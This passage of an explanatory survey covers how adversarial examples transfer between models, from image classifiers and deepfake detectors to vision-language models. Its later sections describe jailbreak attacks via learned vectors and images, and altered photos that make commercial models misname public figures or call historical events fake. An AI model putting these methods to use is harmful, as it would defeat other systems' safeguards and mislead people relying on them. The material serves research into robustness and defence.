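Here k is the number of surrogates and pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the target class. A change that works on several networks is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. When four networks served as surrogates, the fifth assigned the target class to between 11% and 46% of pictures, depending on which network was left out. The three highest rates were for ResNets, each with two other ResNets among its surrogates. Untargeted attacks built on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time.

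These changes were large. The untargeted attacks built on one network typically changed each colour value by about 23 of the 255 levels, and the targeted attacks built on four networks changed each value by about 30. Changes of less than 2 levels fooled the network they were built on but transferred poorly to others.

The group also submitted targeted pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without using its answers to build the attack. They didn't know its model or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. The researchers judged that 76% of the pictures built using four networks got labels unrelated to their true content, and 18% got labels close to the target. For pictures built using a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%.

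### One change for many pictures

Some perturbations transfer between pictures as well as between models. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change v, no larger than ε, for which

f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of pictures x

The algorithm goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If adding the current v to a picture doesn't change its label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats this until v changes the labels of enough pictures in the set.

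It is easy to find one change that fools a two-class linear classifier on many pictures, because the best attack on one cat is also the best attack on every other cat. In a deep network the gradient varies from picture to picture, so it is more surprising that one change can work on most of them. Using 10,000 ImageNet pictures and changing each colour value by at most 10 levels, the group found universal perturbations for six networks. Each changed the label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new pictures. A perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, still fooled one network on more than 30% of new pictures.

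The group tried each perturbation on the other five networks, where it changed between 39% and 74% of labels. The perturbation for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on every other network. These figures count every changed label, including any that changed from wrong to right, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates above. An attacker can compute such a perturbation once, then add it to any picture without calculating a gradient or querying the target model.

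### The attack matters as well as the models

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under common settings on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives results for four attacks built on the same ResNet-50. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
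|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| GRA, a recent transfer attack | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

The plain ten-step attack fools the surrogate much more often than the one-step attack, but it fools each victim in the table less often. Momentum, which adds a running average of earlier gradients to each new one, largely reverses this drop. The best attack in the table fools ViT six times as often as the plain ten-step attack, with the same surrogate and victim. A transfer rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the pair of models.

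Transfer rates can range from 0% to 100% even between models that differ only in random seed. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022) trained the same small digit network ten times on the same data, then attacked the first copy using a picture of a 1. None of the altered pictures from three attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, fooled any of the other nine copies. With another attack, between 62% and 100% did. These figures are for a single picture, but the researchers report similar results for many others.

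### Sixty deepfake detectors

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) studied what makes two models share weaknesses. A deepfake detector decides whether a picture of a person is authentic or AI-manipulated. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Pretraining is an earlier round of training on a more general task, in this case either ImageNet classification or face recognition.

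They used each of 60 detectors in turn as the surrogate, attacking 2,000 manipulated pictures on it with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested the results on the other 59. They did this with a version of AutoAttack and with a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to keep working when the picture is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or noisy, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors for each attack. Both attacks fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time on average, but the average transfer rates were only 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

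To separate the factors, the team compared pairs that shared a property with pairs that didn't, holding the other properties fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the transfer rate.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
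| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, shared pretraining affected transfer the most. Without adjusting for other factors, the average transfer rate was 33% between detectors pretrained on face recognition and 27% between those pretrained on ImageNet. Between the two groups, it was 6% in one direction and 12% in the other. Later training on deepfakes evidently leaves many weaknesses from pretraining in place.

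The team trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure how much the rates vary with the random seed. Many of the detectors were also mediocre. Given one real and one fake picture from a mixed collection, they scored the fake as more suspicious about 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Low rates from badly matched surrogates

A low transfer rate is weak evidence that the victim is robust, because the surrogate may have been a poor match. Suppose a company tests its model with ten surrogates, and attacks from nine of them succeed 2% of the time while attacks from the tenth succeed 60% of the time. The average is 7.8%, but an attacker who uses the tenth will do far better. Transfer also depends on how the surrogate was trained. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than those built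 on ordinary ones.

An average success rate can hide how often at least one of many attacks works. For each picture, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any altered version from the other 59 detectors, using either attack, fooled the victim. At least one did for 96.37% of pictures on average. When they excluded every surrogate that had the victim's exact design or had trained on all the manipulated pictures in the victim's training set, the figure was still 64.48%. This stricter test allowed surrogates with the same pretraining as the victim, which may account for much of the remaining success.

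Both figures are upper limits on what an attacker could achieve with this collection. Even the stricter test involves trying at least 60 versions of each picture, and an attacker with a single attempt wouldn't know which to choose. One who can keep submitting versions and see the model's answers could come much closer to those limits.

A reliable way to predict transfer would let companies choose better surrogates for testing. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tried to predict it for 20 image networks from a score of how similar their internal activations are. They found no attack whose transfer correlated consistently with similarity across networks. A decision tree predicted the rates accurately for two groups of attacks, but those rates varied by only about 3 percentage points, so guessing the average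 would also have been close. Several attacks succeeded more often on other networks than the 87% average on the networks they were built for, so the counts may include errors that the attacks didn't cause.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, nevertheless propose using the same score to choose surrogates. Since nobody can test every attack and surrogate, they recommend at least one surrogate that resembles the victim and at least one that doesn't, and preferably five or more in total. They suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then using a statistical model to estimate the overall risk. They haven't yet tested whether this predicts real attacks. Using varied surrogates is sensible even if the score is a poor guide, because the result then depends less on how well any one surrogate happens to match the victim.

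### Many products, one pretrained model

Keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection if an attacker can easily obtain a good surrogate, which public pretrained models often make possible. Companies commonly train such a model further on their own data and keep the resulting parameters private, but an attacker can download the original model and train a surrogate from it.

If many products start from the same pretrained model, an attack developed on one may also work on others, even if their owners use different data and never share parameters. Mamede and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks developed using only a pretrained model fooled models that other people had fine-tuned from it. Retraining one product to resist an attack would leave the rest exposed. They suggest testing whether making the pretrained model robust would reduce transfer to the models built on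 it.

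## Why do attacks transfer, and when do they fail to?

Two networks trained separately can have completely different parameters and still fail on the same altered picture. In 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offered an explanation based on its linear argument. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the same data, because otherwise it wouldn't work on new pictures. If deep networks behave much like linear classifiers, their input gradients should point in similar directions, and a change built for one network will usually raise the loss of the other. To fool the second network, the change only needs a positive dot product with that network's gradient and enough length to reach the decision boundary.

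This would also explain why networks often agree on the wrong answer. The 2014 paper tested the idea on handwritten digits by attacking a deep network and giving the altered digits to two shallow models, a linear model and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network answers confidently only near patterns it has stored, so it should share fewer of a linear model's mistakes. When the linear model and the deep network were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the deep network were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time, which is still far above chance with nine wrong digits to choose from. The paper suggests that the RBF network is partly linear too. Some of the agreement could also come from the digits themselves, since any classifier that misreads a 4 is likely to call it a 9.

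### How many attack directions do two models share?

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the separate directions in which an attacker can fool a network on one picture. Suppose the loss is roughly linear, and a step straight along the gradient causes an error after using only a share α of the ℓ2 budget. A full-length step then causes the error in any direction whose cosine similarity with the gradient is at least α. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions can add up to at most 1, so the largest number of perpendicular directions that work is

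k = 1/α²

rounded down. A network that fails after a fifth of the budget has 25 of them.

On digits, with a budget of 5, the group found an average of 44 such directions for one fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of these directions, scaled to the full budget, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the group found an average of 15 directions for the first, and 2 of them also fooled the second, though random mixtures still fooled the second 63% of the time. The budget was large, equal to a change of 0.18 in every pixel. By the formula, halving it would cut the number of directions to a quarter.

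Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. They started at each test digit and moved in the direction of an attack, a digit of another class, or a random input. In most cases, the boundaries of two models were closer to each other than to the digit. An attack that slightly overshoots the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the victim's as well. In one test, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the digit on average, and the distance between the two boundaries was 0.32. Adversarial training of the victim increased that distance only to 0.63, so an attack of length 5 was still easily long enough to cross both.

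Some directions that fool several models come from the data and not from any particular model. In one experiment, researchers shifted each image of a 3 or 7 by a distance of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. They did not use a model to choose this direction. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional network.

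Attacks don't always transfer, even between two fragile models. On ordinary pictures of 3s and 7s, attacks transferred more than 60% of the time between a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues then changed two central pixels in every picture to have the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. Neither pixel predicts the digit on its own, so the linear classifier ignored them, but their product predicts it perfectly, and the quadratic classifier relied on it. An attacker could fool the quadratic classifier by changing signs in those two pixels, and the linear one by the usual faint change across the picture, but neither attack worked on the other model. This fits the non-robust features and superposition accounts, in which models share attacks when they learn the same patterns or arrange them in the same way.

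### Gradient size, alignment and a stable surrogate

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what determines the damage to the victim. Write ℓ for the victim's loss and ℓ̂ for the surrogate's. For a small change δ, the victim's loss is approximately

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x)

The attacker doesn't know ∇ℓ, so with an ℓ2 budget of ε the best available step follows the surrogate's gradient:

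δ = ε · ∇ℓ̂(x) / ‖∇ℓ̂(x)‖

Substituting this step into the first formula gives

rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the victim's gradient sets the damage that a white-box attacker could do. The cosine, called gradient alignment, is the share of that damage that survives the transfer. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

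An attack can transfer even when the surrogate's and victim's gradients are only weakly aligned. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With a cosine of 0.2, the attacker needs a change five times as long as a white-box attacker would, but fragile networks often fail well within a fifth of the budget, so the longer change can still fit. The formula may also explain why attacks built on several surrogates transfer better. If the gradients of four surrogates and the victim all have the same length and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, averaging the four surrogate gradients raises the cosine with the victim's gradient to 0.32.

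The third factor, which doesn't appear in this expansion, is the variability of the surrogate's loss. Demontis and colleagues define it as the variance of the loss on a given input across surrogates trained on different samples of data. If this variance is high, the search may settle on a peak that exists only in the surrogate the attacker used.

They tested these factors on digits and Android malware, using several learning methods with strong and weak regularisation. Strongly regularised victims had smaller gradients and were harder to fool than weakly regularised ones trained by the same method. Attacks built on strongly regularised surrogates generally transferred better, and on digits this held even when the surrogate had only a fifth as much training data as the victim. Attacks also kept more of their white-box damage when the surrogate's and victim's gradients were better aligned.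 The result helps explain transfer but is harder to use for predicting it, because an attacker who can measure alignment already has the victim's gradient.

### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack directly but can make it a better surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. It used eight small surrogates to attack sixteen larger victims, changing the pictures by up to 16 colour levels. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on the attacked pictures, so a lower figure means better transfer.

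| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victim | Ordinary victim |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The choice of surrogate made a difference of 35 percentage points against adversarially trained victims, but only 6 against ordinary ones. The proposed reason is that adversarially trained networks rely on visible parts of an object, which other networks also use, while ordinary networks rely more on fine texture that is specific to each design. The evidence is a few maps showing which pixels mattered to a network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network's map highlighted the head, body and legs, while the ordinary network's highlighted feathers and patches of background. These maps make the explanation plausible but are too few to establish it.

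The attack was also far stronger than these networks could resist. They had trained against changes of 2 levels, and a direct PGD attack of 5 levels already reduced each network's accuracy to less than 13%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well attacks transfer between robust networks when the changes are small enough for them to resist.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports the finding for pairs of robust networks. It compared which parts of the input different classifiers were sensitive to. The similarity was near zero whenever at least one network was ordinary, but consistently positive when both were robust, even if their designs differed. Transfer followed the same pattern. Between robust networks, plain PGD did about as well as the strongest of the tested attacks designed for transfer. In the formula above, adversarial training makes the victim's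 gradient smaller but can bring it closer to the gradients of other robust networks.

More adversarial training doesn't necessarily produce a better surrogate. Surrogates trained on only mildly attacked pictures often transfer best, which *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) attributes to a trade-off. In its account, adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but also makes its gradients less similar to the victim's, which hurts transfer. The paper suggests that similarity falls because attacked training pictures lie off the data manifold, so the surrogate learns from a different distribution than the victim did. The lost similarity matters less if the victim has also learned from attacked pictures, which may be why transfer between robust networks is so strong.

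### Changing activations instead of inputs

All these attacks change the input. Someone who can edit a network while it runs could change its internal activations instead, and Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that such attacks normally fail on other networks. Their proof uses a network that turns an input x into H activations φ(x) and adds them up with weights w:

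f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network computes the same function with rotated activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. The two rotations cancel:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Every change to the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both networks. A change δ to the activations doesn't. It adds w · δ to the first network's output and w · (Qδ) to the second's. For a fixed Euclidean length, the most damaging δ for the first network is parallel to w. The transfer ratio R, which is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then

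R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy, so the attack transfers fully only if the rotation leaves w where it was. If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and R is distributed like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√H. For large H its distribution is nearly normal, and the average absolute value of a normally distributed number with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The typical size of the transfer ratio is therefore

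average |R| ≈ √( 2 / (πH) )

With H = 4,096, the width of several language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this is about 1.2%. The ratio is negative half the time, so the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The chance that the effect on the second network is at least a tenth of the original, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

The result about inputs is true almost by definition, since two networks that compute the same function make the same mistakes. Networks trained separately compute similar functions on natural pictures, but the proof doesn't establish how similar those functions are on attacked pictures, which gradient alignment measures. The more informative half of the proof shows that two networks can give the same output for every possible input while an attack on the activations of one has almost no effect on the other.

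### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the prediction on ten CIFAR-10 networks that had the same design and differed only in random seed. For 20 pictures of one class, they looked for a single change that would make the networks choose a particular wrong class. When they changed the pixels, the attack worked about as well on other networks as on those it was built on, or slightly less well. When they changed the activations in a later layer, the attack still fooled the original networks but rarely the others. Changes in the first layer occasionally transferred to some extent, perhaps because the networks' activations hadn't yet diverged much there. Making the changes larger or building the attack on more networks didn't help the activation attacks. The pixel changes were well above the standard limit, so this test provides little evidence about faint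 ones.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They attacked the models' activations by placing learned vectors, which correspond to no real words, in front of the unchanged text. They tested eight models, in three groups whose members had activations of the same width. The vectors could jailbreak the model they were built on, though results varied a great deal between runs. They mostly had no effect on the other models in the group. However, Gupta and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zou and colleagues in which jailbreaks made of ordinary text were built on open models and also worked on commercial ones.

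The vectors did transfer between closely related models. The group fine-tuned one language model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 versions, including the original. Attacks on one version consistently worked on others, often just as well. The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

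They also measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall arrangement of activations and ignores rotations. The fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99, but some unrelated models scored almost as high. The proof would predict this, because two models can arrange concepts in the same pattern and still use different directions for them. It may also explain part of the link between shared pretraining and transfer that Mamede and colleagues found in deepfake detectors, although their attacks changed pixels.

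### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many are built from existing parts. A vision encoder turns the image into activations, a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

An attacker who has a vision-language model's parameters can make pictures that jailbreak it. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested whether such pictures would also jailbreak other models, using more than 40 models. The pictures were universal, meaning each had to work with many different harmful requests. They almost never transferred, except for partial successes between models that had started from identical parameters and differed only in further training or additional data. Even then, transfer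 failed between models whose projector and language model were trained in one stage and those trained in two. The study concluded that the way visual information enters the language model matters a great deal for transfer.

Gupta and colleagues explain the failure by treating a picture as something like a change to the language model's activations. They compared the activations of different vision-language models on the same pictures and found that no two models were similar immediately after the projector. By the last layer of the language model, pairs that used the same underlying language model had become similar again. The group then skipped the encoder and projector and built attacks directly on the vectors that the language model receives, and these attacks transferred. Text jailbreaks built on two vision-language models at a time also transferred to 14 others, with success rates from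 0% to 100%, and seemed to work best when the language model was the same.

This is good evidence that the projector blocks transfer in models assembled from parts, but the comparison with activation attacks is only an analogy. Pixels are part of the input to a vision-language model, so if two such models computed the same function, an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between them. The failures show that the models respond differently to these unusual images. The attack on the vectors succeeded, but it doesn't provide an image to submit, because nobody has shown that real pixels could produce those vectors in several models. Gupta and colleagues also note that their proof covers only rotations and that they didn't test models that process images and text together from the start. Rando and colleagues had earlier found that image jailbreaks transferred poorly between models of that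 kind too.

### Pictures that closed models misdescribe

It is much easier to make another model misread a picture. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* altered photographs so that several public CLIP encoders produced activations close to those for a chosen target picture or phrase. The attack used ordinary PGD, usually with the standard perturbation budget of 8/255. It is an input attack in Gupta and colleagues' sense because the attacker changes only pixels, even though the attacker measures success by activations. The study then submitted the altered photographs to commercial models, without using those models' parameters.

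In one test, the researchers altered photographs of ten public figures, each towards the other nine, and asked four models to name the person.

| Model | Failed to name the real person | Named the attacker's chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

As with image classifiers, it is easier to cause some error than a specific one. Another test used photographs of eight well-known historical events, altered towards the phrase "fake news". Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of trials, and a Gemini 3 model did so in all of them.

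The attack was weakest on pictures containing prominent text. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, probably because the models could read the words. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, unless the question directed them to the text. Pictures of medicine packets required a perturbation budget of 32/255. The researchers also note that changes built on CLIP tend to contain faintly visible features, even at 4 or 8 colour levels, and suggest that this may partly explain why they transfer so well.

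Later work from 2026 reports similar results on newer closed models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment...* describes an attack that was tested in October 2026 on 1,000 pairs of pictures. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) shows models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 describing a picture of a butterfly as a person resting among cats, although the models disagreed about the details of the false scene in another picture.

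*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested four older transfer attacks on six closed models and counted a success only when a similarity score reached 0.9. All four scored 0% on every model, with average similarities of 0.06 or less. High success rates therefore depend on the method as well as the target models, and a test that requires only the right name is easier to pass than one that requires a closely matching description.

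*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* attributes the difference in transfer between misreadings and jailbreaks to what each attack has to change. A misreading targets basic visual representations that many models share. Any competent model has to recognise real dogs, so a change that makes a panda look more like a dog to several encoders has a good chance of working on another. A universal jailbreak needs a picture that overrides the language model's refusals, whatever the request. No natural picture does this, so training does little to make different models respond to such a picture in the same way.

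The experiments also differ in other ways. The misreading attacks usually built a separate change for each picture, while the 2024 study required one picture to work for many requests. Gupta and colleagues note that the image attacks that transferred in earlier work had often aimed at one particular output, generally toxic text, or visible changes in the picture's meaning, and they leave open which of these differences matters most. The 2024 study used complete vision-language models as surrogates, while the 2026 study used only image encoders. None of these studies changed only the attacker's goal while keeping the models, surrogates and budget the same.

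## Are deep networks more vulnerable than other classifiers, or than brains?

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, considered it a myth that deep learning is more vulnerable than other machine learning. He wrote in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that every model tested so far could be fooled, including simple ones such as nearest neighbours, and that deep networks with adversarial training resisted attacks best.

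Some of the evidence is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which attacked several models with a single step of 0.25 per pixel on handwritten digits:

| Model | Error rate on attacked digits |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 99.9% |
| Deep generative model, trained to model the digits themselves | 97.5% |
| Twelve deep networks combined | 91.1% |
| One deep network | 89.4% |
| Radial basis function network | 55.4% |
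| Deep network with adversarial training | 17.9% |

The best result came from a network trained against this same one-step attack, so it may not hold against stronger ones. Even if every model can be fooled, some may be much easier to fool than others. To compare models fairly, researchers need to test them on the same pictures and measure the smallest change that fools each one.

### Seven classifiers on one task

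Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, made such a comparison. They trained seven classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then searched for the smallest change that would fool each one on 100 digits that all seven classified correctly. They measured size in four ways, including the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Two of the models were linear, with error rates of 1.5% on unaltered digits. The other five had error rates of 0.20% to 0.25%:

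- Boosted trees and a random forest add up the answers of many decision trees.
- A small deep network had three hidden layers.
- A shallow model took the highest score from 30 linear classifiers for each digit.
- A support vector machine compared each new digit with stored training digits.

The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool by every measure, and the support vector machine appeared to be the hardest. The deep network was in between, with results very similar to the shallow model's. The deep network and the support vector machine may be more fragile than they looked, because the researchers had to test them with a gradient search, which may miss the smallest change that fools the model. For the other five models, they used a solver that finds this change exactly.

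A model that is far from linear can still be very easy to fool. A decision tree, for example, is fragile for a different reason than a linear classifier. It might test whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.50. Raising that pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 can then change the tree's answer as much as raising it from 0 to 1, so an attacker can look for pixels that are already close to a threshold.

Trees can also be trained to resist attacks, though the benefit may be narrow. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on digits in which an attacker had changed up to 28 pixels by any amount. Fooling the new trees took more altered pixels than fooling any other model, and they lost no accuracy, but they were easier to fool than the original trees by the other three measures. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) trained trees against ℓ∞ attacks. In one comparison, the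 average change that fooled ordinary trees was between 0.010 and 0.024 per input, compared with about 0.049 for the robust ones.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier is guaranteed to give the same answer if the change to its input is small enough. Suppose a picture of a cat is 10 units from the closest cat in the training set and 12 from the closest dog. Changing the picture by less than 1 unit leaves it less than 11 from that cat and more than 11 from every dog, so the answer stays "cat". In general, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than half the difference between the two distances.

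Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, compared this classifier with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10. They tested each of the 45 pairs of classes separately, such as dogs against frogs, and averaged the results. The adversarially trained networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Classifier | Unaltered pictures | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, 1.74 |
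|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Network, ordinary training | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| Network, ordinary training stopped early | 74.3% | 53.2% | 36.0% |
| Network, adversarial training | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier was much more robust than the ordinary network, but also less accurate. Stopping the network's training early lowered its accuracy to about the same level, and the robustness gap under the ℓ∞ attack shrank from 26 points to less than 6. Part of the gap may therefore come from how closely the network fits its training data. Under the ℓ2 attack, the nearest-neighbour classifier was still clearly more robust than every network.

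These figures have weaknesses. The ordinary networks were less accurate on unaltered pictures than the adversarially trained ones, which reverses the usual pattern and suggests the ordinary networks were poorly trained. The networks mainly faced one kind of attack, so their true robust accuracy could be lower. The paper's results for handwritten digits can't all be right. It gives the nearest-neighbour classifier 79.4% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and 85.4% under an ℓ2 budget of 8.4, but the second budget allows every change the first does, and more.

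Other tests of nearest neighbours are hard to interpret because the classifier's answer stays constant and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) found that attacks designed for networks greatly overestimate the change needed to fool it. This may explain a result in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), where nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy on digits altered by up to 0.5 per pixel, while an adversarially trained network fell to 0%. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could keep 78% accuracy against the best possible attack. The same paper describes an attack designed for nearest neighbours, which produced digits that began to look like the target digit.

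### Why radial basis function networks resist

A radial basis function (RBF) unit stores a pattern c and responds to an input x according to how close x is to that pattern:

h(x) = exp(−β‖x − c‖²)

The constant β sets how quickly the response fades with distance from the stored pattern. With β = 1, the response is 1 at the stored pattern, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3. A linear unit's response keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights, so a step away from the training data can make a linear classifier more confident, whereas it usually makes an RBF network less confident about every class. An attacker has to move the input close to a stored pattern of another class to get a confident wrong answer from an RBF network.

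In the digit experiments in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the RBF network made many errors under attack, but its confidence in them was very low. The paper also tested models on random noise, and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. The deep network made this error on 98.35% of the noise samples, the linear classifier on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none.

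However, an RBF unit also responds weakly to inputs that have changed in harmless ways. Moving a digit a few pixels to the left can put it far from the stored pattern, although it is still the same digit. The 2014 paper tried to solve this with deeper RBF networks, but every version that resisted attacks had a high error rate even on its training data.

Later work made deeper versions more accurate. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) describes a network that could reject adversarial examples because its confidence in them was low, while an ordinary convolutional network accepted them. One version classified 98.91% of unaltered test inputs correctly but resisted attacks less well than the others. *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) added RBF layers to convolutional networks, with a setting that trades accuracy for robustness. The CIFAR-10 experiments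 used a value chosen to keep accuracy on unaltered pictures at 85% or above, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network.

Low confidence helps only if the system can refuse to answer, and Goodfellow points out that a spammer still gains something if a filter refuses to process a message. RBF models may also look more robust than they are, because their response is almost flat far from the stored patterns and a gradient attack has little gradient to follow there. The support vector machine that did best in the seven-model comparison also used RBF responses, and its score came from a gradient search.

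### Separating the learner from the task

Engineers tend to use deep networks for images, sound and text, and often use trees or linear models for tables. A table of loan applications might have 20 columns, while a standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers and one second of speech commonly has 16,000. By the linear argument, a tailored change shifts the output more than random noise of the same size does, by a factor of about 4.5 for the table and 388 for the picture. If we compared a tree on the table with a network on the picture, any difference in vulnerability would therefore mostly reflect the tasks rather than the classifiers.

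Perturbation budgets for images and tabular data aren't comparable either. A 3% change to every pixel is hard to see, but a 3% change to every column of a loan application could give the applicant a different income and age, and a fractional number of children.

Holding the task fixed removes this problem but creates another for photographs, because simple learners that work directly on pixels aren't accurate enough. For this reason, Hagai and Weiss don't recommend nearest neighbours on raw pixels. Comparing robustness is only informative when accuracy is similar, since a classifier that called every picture a cat would be perfectly robust but useless. Handwritten digits are one of the few tasks where very different learners reach similar accuracy, so the fairest comparison uses much simpler pictures than the ones that made adversarial examples famous.

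### Fooling people who have little time

Goodfellow also argued that people don't share this weakness. Attacks transfer between models, so if people did share it, pictures made to fool networks would work as optical illusions on people. He later helped to test this idea.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built attacks on ten ImageNet networks at once. They added a layer to each network that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as human vision does. The attacks changed each colour value by up to 32 levels, four times the standard limit for CIFAR-10. Then 38 people saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

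The attack could lower accuracy simply by making the picture harder to see. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but removed its effect on networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the comparison for what appear to be the same 38 people. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real attack than with the control (95% confidence interval), a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

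In a second test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they saw an aeroplane altered by up to 40 levels towards "dog" and were asked whether it was a cat or a dog. They chose the class the attack aimed for more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. This result is harder to explain by poor visibility.

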